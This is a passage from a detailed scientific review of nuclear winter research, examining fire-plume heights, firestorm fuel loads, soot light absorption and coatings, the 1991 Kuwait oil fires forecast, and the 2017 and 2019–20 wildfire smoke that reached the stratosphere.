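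A third team, Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore, varied the amount of fuel in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They simulated individual fire plumes with a weather model and fed the soot into a global climate model. With about 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the soot stayed in the lower and middle troposphere, soon fell out and had no global effect. More intense fires put more soot into the upper troposphere and affected the climate more. According to ZME Science, a popular science site, the team expected global cooling of 1 to 1.5 °C if the bombs ignited dense urban areas, and little or none if they ignited suburbs.

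This is the most informative result in the dispute because the same pair of models can produce either side's answer, depending on the fuel. It also suggests that institution alone does not explain the disagreement, since Livermore is a weapons laboratory too and its team found substantial cooling in some cases. An obvious next step is for the other two teams to run each other's fuel loads, but Ross reports that the weapons laboratories do not collaborate with the university scientists, who learn of the laboratories' work from conferences and publications.

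Burning more fuel produces more soot and more heat, and the heat carries the soot higher. Halving the fuel load can therefore reduce the soot that reaches the stratosphere by much more than half.

### Heat from condensing water

The height of a plume also depends on the weather around the fire. A fire draws in air and lifts it. As the air rises it cools, and some of its water vapour condenses into cloud. Each gram of vapour that condenses in a kilogram of air releases enough heat to warm that air by about 2.5 °C, so the air rises further and takes the smoke with it.

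Three teams have simulated fire plumes in three dimensions and in enough detail to follow the turbulence: Wagman and colleagues, Redfern and colleagues (2021), who included Toon and Bardeen, and Tarshish and Romps (2022). According to the National Academies committee, their work shows that the heat from condensing water can raise a plume by several kilometres. When Wagman's team at Livermore simulated the same fire in air with normal moisture, half the moisture and none, the plume was much lower in the drier runs.

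This is an interaction in the sense of factor separation. Without a fire there is no smoke plume in dry or moist air, so F₀ and the plume height in the run with moisture alone are both zero. The interaction is therefore the plume's height in moist air minus its height in dry air, which is several kilometres. A model that leaves out condensation could predict plumes in desert air very well and still put the smoke from a humid city in the wrong layer of the atmosphere.

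Condensing moisture helps the smoke rise, but it can also produce rain inside the plume, which removes soot. A fixed R of 0.8 cannot represent this, because R and the height the smoke reaches both depend on how much water condenses. Smoke can also hinder rain by providing so many particles that the droplets stay too small to fall. Most plume studies leave out these effects and treat the smoke as if it only drifted with the air. The committee calls the removal of particles by rain a major unknown.

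Strong winds also mix cooler outside air into the plume and keep it lower. A broad fire sends smoke higher than a long, thin one of the same area because less outside air reaches its core. The stratosphere begins at 7 or 8 kilometres near the poles and at 16 to 18 near the Equator. A 12-kilometre plume could therefore put smoke directly into the stratosphere over a far northern city, but over southern India the smoke would still need several kilometres of self-lofting.

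### What the wartime fires can test

The firestorms in Hamburg, Dresden and Hiroshima during the Second World War are the closest we have to a test of this part of the chain. At Hiroshima, the fires took about half an hour to become widespread, and the violent phase lasted from about 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. The bomb's own cloud had risen and drifted away well before this phase, so heat from the burning city lifted the smoke. Toon and colleagues calculated that the fire released more than a thousand times as much heat as the bomb.

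That calculation assumes a fuel load of 160 kilograms per square metre. A 1965 study of firestorms, which the National Academies committee cites, put Hiroshima's load at 39. That would reduce the heat to about a quarter. Because the estimates differ by a factor of four, we cannot use the Hiroshima fire to determine precisely how high a plume rises from a given amount of fuel.

The same 1965 study proposed four conditions for a firestorm: at least 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings on fire at once, wind below 3.6 metres per second and a burning area above 1.3 square kilometres. The fuel threshold is the estimate for Hiroshima, the case with the least fuel in the study, so it does not rule out a firestorm in a city with 30 kilograms. Whole American cities average 14 to 21 kilograms, and Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* mentions the view that US and Soviet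 cities hold too little fuel for firestorms. But these averages include suburbs, and city centres can be far above the threshold.

The fire at Nagasaki burned only about a quarter of the area that burned at Hiroshima, although the bombs were similar in size. Possible reasons include less fuel, gaps that stopped the flames, and hills that shielded part of the city from the flash. Toon and colleagues assumed that every bomb would start a fire the size of Hiroshima's. If half the bombs instead started fires the size of Nagasaki's, with the same fuel load, the total soot would fall from 6.5 to about 4 Tg, but two cities are too few to determine the right mixture.

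The fire in Hamburg provides a partial test of simulated plume heights. The top of its smoke was estimated at 9 to 12 kilometres, and a 1986 simulation gave 12 kilometres above the fire and 8 kilometres downwind. The agreement is encouraging, but it covers only one fire, and observers in a bombed city could judge the height only roughly.

Nobody could measure how much soot the wartime fires sent into the stratosphere. Toon and colleagues estimated that Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki together might have put up 5 percent as much smoke as the hundred-bomb war they modeled. Spread around the globe, this smoke would have had an optical depth of about 0.0035, too little for the instruments of the time to detect. The lack of any recorded dimming in 1945 is therefore not evidence for or against the nuclear winter forecast.

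### Larger wars and modern cities

The formula multiplies the number of bombs by the area each one burns, so it becomes less reliable in a large war. When bombs fall close together, their fires overlap, and the same fuel cannot burn twice. Other bombs hit places with little to burn. Toon and colleagues estimated that small bombs on city centres would produce a hundred times as much smoke per kiloton as the large bombs of a full-scale war, so the 6.5 Tg cannot simply be scaled up to a war of that size.

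Estimates for full-scale wars have accordingly varied widely. The first nuclear winter study, in 1983, assumed 225 Tg of smoke, including about 70 Tg of soot. In its scenario, burning cities produced 46 Tg of that soot, of which only about 3.5 Tg went directly into the stratosphere. In 1989 R. D. Small estimated that 4,300 targets in the United States would produce 37 Tg of smoke. Turco and colleagues (1990) estimated that a full-scale war would emit 20 to 290 Tg. Many climate modellers have since used 150 Tg of soot, which is near the middle of that range.

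The National Academies committee considers city fires poorly understood partly because of new building materials and fire standards, and partly because the effects of the blast on fires are uncertain. In some cases, collapsing buildings may reduce the initial fires by 30 to 40 percent, and concrete debris can cover fuel and keep it from burning. But broken gas pipes and damaged equipment start new fires, and nobody knows how well rubble burns in the following hours. A second explosion nearby might put out the fires from the first, but those fires could also restart.

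Climate studies usually assume that every bomb causes a firestorm. The committee considered this unlikely and knew of no climate study that had applied the published conditions for firestorms. It recommended surveying what modern cities contain and measuring the smoke produced when built-up areas burn. Toon and colleagues had already suggested in 2007 that surveying fuel in developing countries would be a relatively easy way to reduce the uncertainty.

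## How well do measurements fix the amount of sunlight that soot absorbs?

The dispute over the source term is about how many grams of soot would rise into the atmosphere. Researchers know much more about how much light each gram absorbs, because they can make soot in a laboratory and measure its absorption. They express the result as an area per gram, called the mass absorption cross-section. At 7.5 square metres per gram, one gram of soot absorbs as much light from a beam as a black screen of 7.5 square metres facing the beam, provided the particles do not shade one another.

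### The standard value

The figure of 7.5 ± 1.2 comes from Bond and Bergstrom's 2006 review, *Light Absorption by Carbonaceous Particles*, and later studies still use it as their reference. It applies to fresh, uncoated soot in green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres (nm), near the middle of the visible range.

To get such a figure, researchers need to know how much light a volume of smoky air absorbs and how much soot it contains. A photoacoustic instrument measures the absorption by shining a pulsing laser on the smoke. The soot warms up and heats the air around it, the air expands, and a microphone picks up the pressure wave. Another method is to measure how much light a beam loses passing through the smoke and subtract the light that the particles scatter. Older studies often collected soot on a filter and measured how much darker the filter became, but light bounces among the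 fibres and passes the soot more than once, so these readings are too high unless corrected.

To measure the mass of soot, laboratories can wash out everything that dissolves and weigh the rest. Aircraft often carry a single-particle soot photometer, which sends particles through a laser beam one at a time. The laser heats the soot until it glows, and the brightness of the glow gives its mass.

Most values for soot's absorption in earlier compilations lay between 5 and 13 square metres per gram. Bond and Bergstrom found that much of this spread did not come from the soot. Some entries were calculations or second-hand citations, and many reports of a popular value, 10, went back to a 1967 paper that measured industrial carbon black suspended in water, where soot should absorb 30 to 60 percent more than in air. After Bond and Bergstrom corrected for filters, liquids and wavelengths, 16 of 21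 measurements lay between 6.3 and 8.6. Their average and its standard deviation (±1.2) use 17 of the 21, leaving out the highest, the lowest and two from soot in liquid.

Soot from diesel engines, road tunnels and laboratory flames absorbed about as much light per gram as factory-made carbon black, partly because soot consists of chains of tiny spheres. Each sphere is only a few tens of nanometres across, much smaller than the wavelength of visible light, so light reaches all the material in it. A gram of soot therefore absorbs about the same amount of light whether its chains are long or short.

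Scattering depends more on particle size than absorption does, but the few measurements of it also agree fairly well. Fresh soot scatters about 20 to 30 percent of the light it intercepts and absorbs the rest. Modelling the chain as a single compact sphere 100 nm across gives only about 10 percent scattering. With realistic optical constants, the common formulas for spheres and for chains also give about 30 percent less absorption than measured. The standard absorption value is trustworthy because many measurements agree on it, but a value calculated from theory for an unfamiliar kind of soot is less reliable.

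### How much does a coating add?

As smoke cools, organic vapours condense on the soot and coat it, and chemical reactions in sunlight add more material over the following hours and days. The coating can make the open chain of soot collapse into a compact clump. It also bends light towards the soot inside, roughly as a lens does, so the same gram of soot absorbs more. Researchers call the ratio of coated to uncoated absorption the enhancement.

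Estimates of how much coatings increase soot's absorption of light differ widely. *The role of biomass burning states in light absorption enhancement* cites theory and laboratory work with factors of up to about 3.5, but also field observations with a factor of only 1.06. The low figure comes from California, where in 2010 researchers sampled air from a ship and at a site near Sacramento. They measured how much light the particles absorbed, heated them to drive off the coatings, and measured again. Although many of the coatings were heavy, they had increased absorption by only about 6 percent, less than theory predicted. When the same researchers coated soot from a flame with an oily liquid in the laboratory, absorption rose about as much as the theory predicted.

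This conflicted with the practice of many climate modellers, who multiplied the absorption of soot by about 1.5. Liu, Aiken and colleagues (2015), in *Enhanced light absorption by mixed source black and brown carbon particles*, used the same heating method in the winter of 2012 at Detling, a rural site 45 kilometres southeast of central London where smoke from household fires mixed with traffic exhaust. Coatings increased the soot's absorption by an average factor of 1.3 to 1.4, depending on the wavelength, and the factor grew with the mass of coating per gram of soot. When thinly coated traffic soot dominated, the factor was only about 1.1.

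The heaviest coatings at Detling had only a third as much mass per unit of soot as the heaviest in California, so the mass of the coating cannot be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues suggested that much of the soot elsewhere may sit on the surface of other particles or be only partly enclosed, so that the coating focuses little light onto it. They concluded that modellers should choose the enhancement according to the soot's source and region.

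Some organic carbon, called brown carbon, also absorbs light, mostly blue and violet. At Detling, it accounted for 31 percent of all absorption of violet light, about twice as much as the lens effect. Attributing all the extra absorption to the coating's lens effect would have considerably overestimated that effect.

Later work has explained more of the gap between theory and field measurements. Fierce and colleagues (2020), in *Radiative absorption enhancements by black carbon controlled by particle-to-particle heterogeneity in composition*, traced it to two simplifications. Modellers usually treat each particle as a ball of soot at the exact centre of a round shell, and they often give every particle the same share of coating. To see why the shares matter, suppose a sample contains three grams of coating per gram of soot. If one particle in five carries all the coating, only a fifth of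 the soot can absorb more. Even if the coating doubles that fifth's absorption, the total rises by just 20 percent. Huang, Peng and colleagues found that off-centre soot also helps explain the gap. Their corrections lowered the estimate of soot's warming effect on the present climate by up to 23 percent.

The measurements from California and Detling can therefore both be correct for the air sampled at each place. *Unraveling the Impact of Heterogeneity and Morphology on Light Absorption Enhancement* (2025) supports this, as it found low, medium and high enhancements during one campaign in Hangzhou, China. The simple model of a soot particle as a ball in a shell overestimated absorption, especially when the air was clean.

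By contrast, a recent finding raises the estimates. *Multi core wildfire soot particles found to boost global warming impact* (Seibo, 2026) describes a study in which Chen Xiyao's team examined smoke particles from the wildfire season in Yunnan, China, under electron microscopes. About 21 percent of the soot-bearing particles contained two or more separate cores, especially those larger than 400 nm. Such particles can form when smaller ones collide and stick together. When the team included them in a global model, the average absorption of soot rose by about 19 percent. The effect on real smoke could differ from this model result, but the result shows that describing the particles more realistically does not necessarily lower the estimate.

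### Soot from fire clouds

None of these samples came from the stratosphere. The closest thing to nuclear smoke that aircraft have sampled is smoke from pyrocumulonimbus clouds, which are thunderstorms created by a wildfire's heat that can carry smoke into the stratosphere. *Towering Wildfire Clouds Are Affecting the Stratosphere, and the Climate* (Columbia Climate School, 2023) describes an American research flight over the oceans that encountered such smoke in 2017. The soot had extremely thick coatings. Joseph Katich and others found the same coatings in hours-old smoke from the Williams Flats fire in Washington State in 2019. The coatings were so distinctive that the researchers used them to identify fire-cloud soot in data from 12 airborne missions going back to 2006.

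Beeler, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Light absorption enhancement of black carbon in a pyrocumulonimbus cloud*, worked out how the coatings affect absorption. They used soot photometer readings from seven passes through the Williams Flats smoke and compared them with readings from other air.

| Source of the soot | Average coating per gram of soot |
|---|---|
| Urban air | 1.8 g |
| Wildfires without a fire cloud | 7.3 g |
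| Williams Flats fire cloud | 18.3 g |

The calculated enhancement levelled off at about 2.0 once the coating reached roughly 12 times the mass of the soot, because a thicker coating directs hardly any more light into the core. The ball-in-a-shell model gives up to 2.5 for such particles.

Beeler and colleagues did not measure absorption inside the fire cloud, so the 2.0 comes from an optical model. The model had reproduced measured absorption for the urban and wildfire soot, but those coatings were much thinner on average, so applying it to the fire cloud meant going beyond most of the tested range. The limit still rests on a single fresh plume, though it is more credible because other researchers' measurements in ordinary wildfire smoke also level off near 2.

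Burning cities would probably not give soot such thick coatings. Smoke from fire clouds is only about 2 percent soot by mass, so plenty of organic material is available to coat it. In the first nuclear winter study, published in 1983, soot made up nearly a third of the smoke. Even if all the rest had settled on the soot, each gram of soot would have carried only about 2.2 grams of coating, close to the urban value in the table. The enhancement would then be well below 2, although the study's proportions were assumptions.

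The organic part of the smoke may also absorb a substantial amount of sunlight. *Shortwave absorption by wildfire smoke dominated by dark brown carbon* (Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements of smoke from wildfires in the western United States. One dark type of brown carbon, which is organic, accounted for three-quarters of the absorption at short visible wavelengths and half at long ones, and daylight did not bleach it. A calculation based on soot alone can therefore miss a large share of the light that wildfire smoke absorbs.

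### From grams to lost sunlight

We can now estimate how much sunlight a given mass of soot would stop. If a mass M spreads evenly over the Earth's surface area A, and each gram absorbs k square metres' worth of light, the optical depth from absorption is

d = k × M / A

The Earth's surface measures about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so 5 Tg of soot, or 5 × 10¹² grams, averages about 0.01 grams above each square metre. Multiplying by 7.5 gives a depth of 0.07, at which e^(−0.07), or 93 percent, of the beam gets through. The table shows the same calculation for 150 Tg, and for soot with a coating that makes it absorb 50 percent more. The calculation assumes that the sun is directly overhead.

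| Soot aloft | Absorption per gram | Optical depth | Direct beam let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 7.5 m² | 0.07 | 93% |
| 5 Tg | 11.25 m² | 0.11 | 90% |
| 150 Tg | 7.5 m² | 2.2 | 11% |
| 150 Tg | 11.25 m² | 3.3 | under 4% |

With 5 Tg of soot, the stronger absorption raises the share of sunlight blocked from 7 to 10 percent, nearly in proportion to the increase in absorption. With 150 Tg, the share rises only from 89 to 96 percent, because little light was left to block. Cooling depends mainly on how much sunlight the surface loses, so an error in the absorption value affects the forecast for a small war almost in full, but affects the early cooling forecast for a large war much less. Plants depend on the light that remains, so for them the error matters more after a large war. A drop in remaining light from 93 to 90 percent would barely affect them, but a drop from 11 to under 4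 percent would remove two-thirds of their light.

For a large war, the error also affects how long the darkness lasts. If the mass of soot aloft decays exponentially with a lifetime T, soot that absorbs 1.5 times as much takes about 0.41 T longer (T × ln 1.5) to fall to any given optical depth. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, cite a lifetime of 4.6 years from a 2007 simulation. The delay would be almost two years if the lifetime stayed the same, but stronger absorption also increases self-lofting, which may keep the soot aloft for longer.

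The calculation also assumes that the sun is directly overhead and uses a standard absorption value that holds only for green light. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, its light travels twice as far through the layer, and the share that gets through uncoated soot falls to 86 percent for 5 Tg and about 1 percent for 150 Tg. Fresh soot's absorption is about 10.2 square metres per gram in violet light at 405 nm and 5.3 at 781 nm, just beyond the red, so with the sun overhead, 150 Tg would let through about 5 percent of the violet light and 21 percent of the light at 781 nm.

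Soot also scatters light out of the direct beam. If it scatters a quarter of the light it intercepts, the direct beam under 150 Tg of soot falls from 11 to about 5 percent, though some of the scattered light still reaches the ground from other parts of the sky.

Patchy smoke lets more light through on average than an even layer. If all 150 Tg of soot were over one half of the planet, that half would get about 1 percent of the overhead beam and the other half would get all of it. The average would be about 50 percent, compared with 11 percent for an even layer. An even layer is therefore a poor approximation in the first weeks after a war and a better one later, once winds have spread the soot.

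### What nobody has measured in city smoke

Nuclear winter modellers have made very different assumptions about these properties. For their 150 Tg case in 2007, Robock, Oman and Stenchikov assumed that each gram absorbed only 2.0 square metres' worth of light and scattered another 3.5, to allow for dust and organic carbon mixed in with the soot. Their 150 Tg therefore absorbed as much light as about 40 Tg of soot at the standard value. Coupe and colleagues objected that a model that includes dust and organic carbon should also include their mass. They simulated the same war with pure soot in branching chains, which removed 9.6 to 9.8 square metres' worth of light per gram through absorption and scattering together, close to the value of about 10 that follows from measurements of fresh soot.

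In both simulations, the globe cooled by more than 8 °C on average and much of the Northern Hemisphere had freezing summers. This suggests that the basic forecast for the largest wars does not depend on a precise absorption value, although the later model also removed smoke faster, which may have partly offset its stronger absorption.

No one has flown a soot photometer or a photoacoustic instrument through the smoke of a city firestorm. This gap matters least for the absorption per gram of fresh, bare soot, because engines and flames burning quite different fuels gave similar values. We know much less about what would be mixed with the soot. Nobody has measured how much organic carbon a firestorm would deposit on it, how evenly that carbon would be spread among the particles, whether the soot would end up inside the coating or at its edge, or how much dust from shattered concrete would stick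 to it. These properties determine how much the added material increases the soot's absorption and what share of light the smoke scatters.

It is also unknown how soot from burning cities would change over years in the stratosphere. Modellers have left out organic carbon partly because they assumed it would oxidise quickly there, but the coatings on soot from wildfire clouds hardly changed over months. However, that smoke stayed much lower than the soot in simulations of a large war, and it was gone long before it could age for several years. Coupe and colleagues expect that if the coating survived, each particle would block more light but also fall out of the stratosphere sooner. Their model could not represent the changing mixture of soot and organic carbon, so they could not calculate which effect would be larger.

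## What have real smoke plumes tested?

Researchers have followed several large smoke plumes with aircraft and satellites, but nobody has sampled smoke from a burning modern city. An early plume came from the oil fires in Kuwait in 1991, where a public forecast based on nuclear winter research failed.

### The Kuwait oil fires

Before and during the Gulf War, Iraq threatened to set Kuwait's oil wells on fire. In *A Weapon Beyond Control* (Los Angeles Times, 30 January 1991), Sagan wrote that he expected the soot to spread over South Asia and that it might cover 20 to 40 percent of the Northern Hemisphere. It would dim the sun about as much as the cloud from Tambora, whose 1815 eruption led to the summerless year that Reagan recalled. A single night of frost could destroy the Asian rice crop. Sagan was not certain of this, but he thought it likely enough to affect war plans.

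He did not expect the smoke to rise as high as Tambora's. According to the science magazine Discover (1992), his colleague Richard Turco reasoned that self-lofting would carry much of the smoke into the upper troposphere. Rain would eventually remove it, but the fires might burn for as long as three years and keep replacing it. The forecast therefore depended on a steady supply of new smoke, whereas nuclear winter depends on soot that stays in the stratosphere for years.

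Other researchers expected a much smaller effect. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, a 1991 news item in *Science*, reported that the British Meteorological Office and the Livermore laboratory predicted little effect on global temperatures. Michael MacCracken of Livermore compared the worst plausible cloud to a bad day at Los Angeles airport. Richard Small, who assumed less smoke than Turco did, predicted that most of it would rise only about 3 kilometres.

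Retreating Iraqi troops set most of the fires in late February, igniting 610 wells, storage tanks and refineries. Two research aircraft studied the smoke from 16 May to 12 June. Hobbs and Radke (1992), in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, estimated that the fires were burning 4.6 million barrels of oil a day and giving off 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, about a twentieth of some worst-case predictions. Even 1,600 kilometres downwind, they never found smoke above about 6 kilometres, while the stratosphere in that region begins at about 13 kilometres.

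The smoke did much of what Sagan had feared near the fires. Only about 10 percent of the sunlight got through the thickest smoke. Bahrain, some 400 kilometres away, was about 4 °C colder than normal and had its coldest May in 35 years. But the monsoon did not fail, and the effects beyond the Gulf region were small.

### Why the smoke stayed low

The colour of the smoke cannot be the main reason the Kuwait oil fires did not bring the feared catastrophe, although *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (Dallas Morning News, 1992) blamed smoke that was not black enough to absorb much heat and loft itself. Hobbs and Radke also found the smoke paler than expected, partly because the wells threw up salt along with the oil. But the merged plume scattered 50 to 60 percent of the light it intercepted and absorbed the rest, which made it slightly darker than nuclear winter calculations assumed at the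 time (60 to 65 percent scattering). Near noon the sun was heating the plume at a rate of about 25 °C per day, and some of the smoke did loft itself.

*Radiative properties, dynamics, and chemical evolution of the smoke* (Herring, 1994) gives a better explanation. The sun-warmed plume did rise as a whole, but slowly because it was so wide. Winds that varied with height and turbulence caused by the heating scattered the smoke before it could reach the upper troposphere.

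The smoke also started low, because the fires were not intense enough to push it through the stable layers of air near the ground. It did not last, probably because its particles took up water readily and clouds and rain removed them within days. Modellers had expected oily smoke to repel water.

### What the failed forecast counts against

Sagan overestimated both the height of the smoke and the area it would cover. His forecast shared some assumptions with the nuclear winter forecast. The 1990 calculations used a soot yield of 3 to 10 percent for burning petroleum, which supplied about a third of their total soot. Kuwait's merged plumes yielded only 0.3 to 0.6 percent. Hobbs and Radke thought that oil fires in a nuclear war would be more like burning pools of oil, and two such pools in Kuwait yielded 1.6 and 2.8 percent. They concluded that the assumed emissions might be too high. But the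 oil burned after the Deepwater Horizon spill yielded more than either pool, so the Kuwait measurements did not settle whether the assumed emissions were too high.

The fires provided almost no evidence about soot in the stratosphere, because the aircraft found no smoke anywhere near it. They also produced less than 1 percent of the smoke expected from a full-scale nuclear war. Turco afterwards called comparisons with nuclear winter "irrelevant", but that goes too far. According to the Dallas Morning News, Sagan's article had suggested that the fires could demonstrate nuclear winter. If a cold summer in Asia would have counted in favour of the theory, a normal one has to count a little against it, or at least against its proponents' judgement of how easily smoke rises.

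Some smoke models did well, so this does not count against smoke models in general. Browning, Allam and Ballard (1991), in *Environmental effects from burning oil wells in Kuwait*, calculated that most of the smoke would stay in the lowest few kilometres and that the monsoon would change no more than it does naturally. In *Climate response to smoke from the burning oil wells in Kuwait* (Bakan and colleagues, 1991), a German climate model showed the Gulf region cooling by 4 °C and no significant effect elsewhere. Browning's team had the advantage of satellite images of the real smoke, which Sagan did not have in January.

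### The Canadian smoke of August 2017

On 12 August 2017, wildfires in British Columbia created five fire clouds at almost the same time, which put smoke into the stratosphere at about 12 kilometres. In *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere* (2019), Yu, Toon and colleagues tracked the smoke with an instrument on the International Space Station, a satellite lidar (a laser radar), and balloons launched from Wyoming. The smoke climbed to 23 kilometres within two months, and satellites could detect it for more than eight months.

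To find out what the smoke was made of, the team ran a climate model many times with different mixtures of soot and organic carbon. The best match was 0.3 Tg of smoke, 2 percent of it soot. With the same mass of smoke, the simulated plume reached only 18 kilometres at 1 percent soot and 25 kilometres at 5 percent. When the team switched off the heating by soot, the smoke soon drifted towards the pole and sank out of the stratosphere.

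The 2 percent is therefore an inference. Yu and colleagues chose the soot share that made the simulated plume rise like the real one, so the matching rise is not evidence that the model is right. A model with an adjustable number can often match one observation even if other parts of it are wrong. If this model mixed too much cold air into the plume, for example, a larger soot share could compensate and the plume would still reach 23 kilometres.

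A fit is still a weak test, because it can fail. If the model had needed 30 percent soot to lift the plume, something would have been wrong with the model, because forest smoke contains far less than that. The fitted 2 percent agrees with samples from the Rim Fire of 2013. The plume's height rules out low soot shares better than high ones, because going from 1 to 2 percent adds 5 kilometres to the rise, but going from 2 to 5 percent adds only 2 kilometres.

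Yu and colleagues also had to adjust how long the smoke lasted in their model. The standard version removed smoke only through air movements and mixing, which gave it a lifetime of about 250 days, but the observed lifetime was about 150 days. They concluded that chemical reactions driven by sunlight were slowly destroying the organic carbon, and they represented all these reactions by a single one between ozone and the smoke. They set the chance that ozone reacts when it collides with smoke at one in a million because that value reproduced the observed decay. At ten times that chance, the smoke would have lasted only 30 to 50 days.

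So the standard model predicted the smoke's lifetime incorrectly, and the team corrected the prediction by fitting a value for the reaction. The correction is plausible, since their other simulations suggested that errors in the modelled winds were a less likely cause of the mismatch. But no separate measurement of the reaction confirmed the value they chose.

| Result | How Yu and colleagues obtained it | Other support |
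|---|---|---|
| Smoke rises when the sun heats its soot | Predicted in the 1980s | Observed rise |
| 0.3 Tg of smoke | Fitted to satellite data | Similar estimates by others |
| 2 percent soot | Fitted to the observed rise | Samples from the Rim Fire |
| Lifetime of 250 days | Calculated without chemical loss | None: the smoke lasted 150 days |
| Rate of chemical loss | Fitted to the observed decay | No direct measurement |
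| Height of the moist, ozone-poor air in the plume | Calculated after the fitting | Satellite data |

The last row is the study's best test of the model. The rising smoke carried up air from the troposphere, which contains more water and less ozone than the stratosphere. Satellites tracked this air in August 2017, and the model put it at about the right heights. The team had apparently not used these measurements to choose the soot share or the reaction rate.

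The general idea of self-lofting was predicted decades before the fire. Hobbs and Radke had reported some self-lofting over the Gulf, and other researchers had published evidence of it in smoke from the Australian fires of February 2009. Toon therefore went a little too far in *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019), a University of Colorado news release, when he said that 2017 was the first time anyone had observed the rise. It was the first time that several instruments recorded a large rise well enough to compare it with a model in detail.

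The 2017 Canadian plume contained only about 0.006 Tg of soot, which the Kuwait fires gave off in less than two days. Kuwait's smoke was also far darker, with 15 to 20 percent soot. But the Canadian smoke started above the weather, where no rain could wash it out and where the thinner air warms more for a given amount of absorbed sunlight. It had months to rise, compared with days for the Kuwait smoke.

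### The Australian smoke of 2019–20

The Australian fires around New Year 2020 put more smoke into the stratosphere than the Canadian ones had. *Global radiative forcing of stratospheric aerosols* (Lebrun, Derimian and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) cites estimates for the two main outbreaks that total 0.3 to 1.1 Tg. Most of the studies it cites put the soot share of the Canadian and Australian smoke at 2 to 3 percent. The largest Australian plume rose from 15 to almost 32 kilometres in three months, and its top passed 35 kilometres. Its heat set the surrounding air spinning, and the resulting vortex kept the smoke from mixing with the air outside. Separate tests of how soot absorbs light and how smoke spreads would not have revealed this interaction.

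Again, researchers mostly fitted the smoke's composition to its behaviour. Lebrun and colleagues calculated how fast the sun would heat the two plumes and adjusted the darkness of the particles until the heating matched the observed rise. The best match came from particles that absorb 5 to 10 percent of the light they intercept for the Australian plume, and 5 percent for the Canadian one. Both values lie within the ranges derived from ground-based lidar measurements, but those ranges are wide. The result also depends heavily on other inputs. Halving the assumed thickness of the Australian plume nearly doubled the calculated heating, so an error in the thickness could easily be mistaken for a difference in soot.

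Los Alamos scientists, including D'Angelo and Reisner, also simulated the Canadian and Australian smoke in 2022 and compared the results with satellite observations. In 2023 Guimond, Reisner and Dubey published a study of such plumes that, according to Lebrun and colleagues, also supports a soot share of 2 to 3 percent. Reisner led the 2018 study that found no nuclear winter after a regional war, so people who disagree sharply about how much soot cities would produce can evidently agree on how much was in these plumes. However, D'Angelo's and Yu's simulations are not fully independent, because both used versions of the same climate model, CESM.

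In *Short- and long-term stratospheric impact of smoke from the 2019–2020 Australian wildfires*, Friberg, Martinsson and Sporre (2023) estimated how fast the smoke disappeared mainly from satellite lidar data, without needing a climate model. Fire clouds that began forming on 29 December put smoke directly into the stratosphere, and half of its optical depth was gone after about 10 days. To check that the smoke had not simply thinned out, they also divided the lidar signal by the amount of water vapour in the same layer. Mixing with clean air dilutes both equally, so a fall in the ratio points to a loss of particle material. The ratio also gave a half-life of 10 days, though from only ten suitable pairs of measurements.

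All three researchers had earlier studied the 2017 smoke and found the same half-life. The two results together are stronger evidence than either alone, because the researchers could compare the later result with a specific value for the 2017 smoke. However, the same researchers used the same lidar both times, so an error in the method could affect both results.

Friberg and colleagues attribute the loss to sunlight breaking down organic carbon. They inferred this by judging other explanations less likely, such as particles settling out or leaving the stratosphere with the air. The way the smoke scattered polarised light also changed during the first month, which suggests the particles were changing shape.

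The 10-day half-life is hard to reconcile with the model of Yu and colleagues, in which organic carbon in the lower stratosphere lasts 6 to 8 months. Part of the organic material may disappear in weeks while the rest survives much longer. Some of the difference may also come from the instruments. Friberg and colleagues found that a satellite sensor that looks sideways through the atmosphere missed the early peak in the Australian smoke because fresh smoke was too dense for it. Rapid loss also fits poorly with the aircraft samples described earlier, in which the coatings on soot hardly changed over months. Chemical loss of organic carbon is well supported, but its speed is not settled.

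The second Australian outbreak, on 4 January, is more relevant to nuclear winter because its fire clouds left most of their smoke in the upper troposphere, where simulations of a war between India and Pakistan also place their soot. Over the next one to two weeks, the smoke layers rose into the stratosphere at about 250 metres a day. Six months later, this smoke made up 80 to 90 percent of what the lidar could still detect from the two outbreaks.

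Friberg and colleagues found signs of self-lofting in these layers, though winds may also have carried some of the smoke into the stratosphere. They could not say what fraction of the smoke failed to reach it, and forecasting city smoke would require that number.

### Did the smoke warm or cool the planet?

Measurements of rising smoke do not show how it affected the climate, so researchers calculate the change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere. A negative number means the Earth loses energy and tends to cool. Lebrun and colleagues compared their results for the Australian smoke with published estimates for both plumes, and the estimates differ even in sign.

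| Plume | Calculated with clouds | Calculated for clear skies |
|---|---|---|
| Canada 2017 | −0.03 to +0.20 | −0.04 |
| Australia 2019–20 | +0.08 to +0.50 | −0.35 to −0.03 |

(Global averages in watts per square metre, over periods that differ from study to study.)

Clouds explain much of the disagreement. Smoke over dark ocean reflects some light that the water would have absorbed, so the planet loses energy, while smoke over bright cloud absorbs light that the cloud would have reflected, so the planet gains energy. Clouds covered 63 percent of the Southern Hemisphere on average in 2020, so estimates that assume clear skies are a poor guide to the real effect. Even the estimates for Canada that include clouds disagree on whether the planet gained or lost energy, because the studies assumed different particles and used different models. NOAA (2023), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere,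 says that the fire-cloud smoke of 2017 cooled the planet overall, but the estimates vary too much to support such a definite claim.

The preprint's figures leave out how the stratosphere adjusts after the smoke warms it. A warmer stratosphere radiates more heat to space, and this loss can be as large as the effect Lebrun and colleagues calculated.

The sign is clearer at the ground, where estimates both with and without clouds show less sunlight arriving, because smoke overhead can only reflect or absorb it. Lebrun and colleagues put the loss from the Australian smoke at about 0.05 watts per square metre with clouds and 0.24 to 0.29 without. Estimates from other teams are mostly larger, and D'Angelo's simulation gave a loss of 3 watts per square metre, though that may not be a global average. Nuclear winter depends on smoke dimming the surface, and the wildfires support that part of the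 theory. They cannot test the forecast of severe cooling, because the effect of such a small change cannot be distinguished from ordinary weather.

### Self-lofting or nuclear winter?

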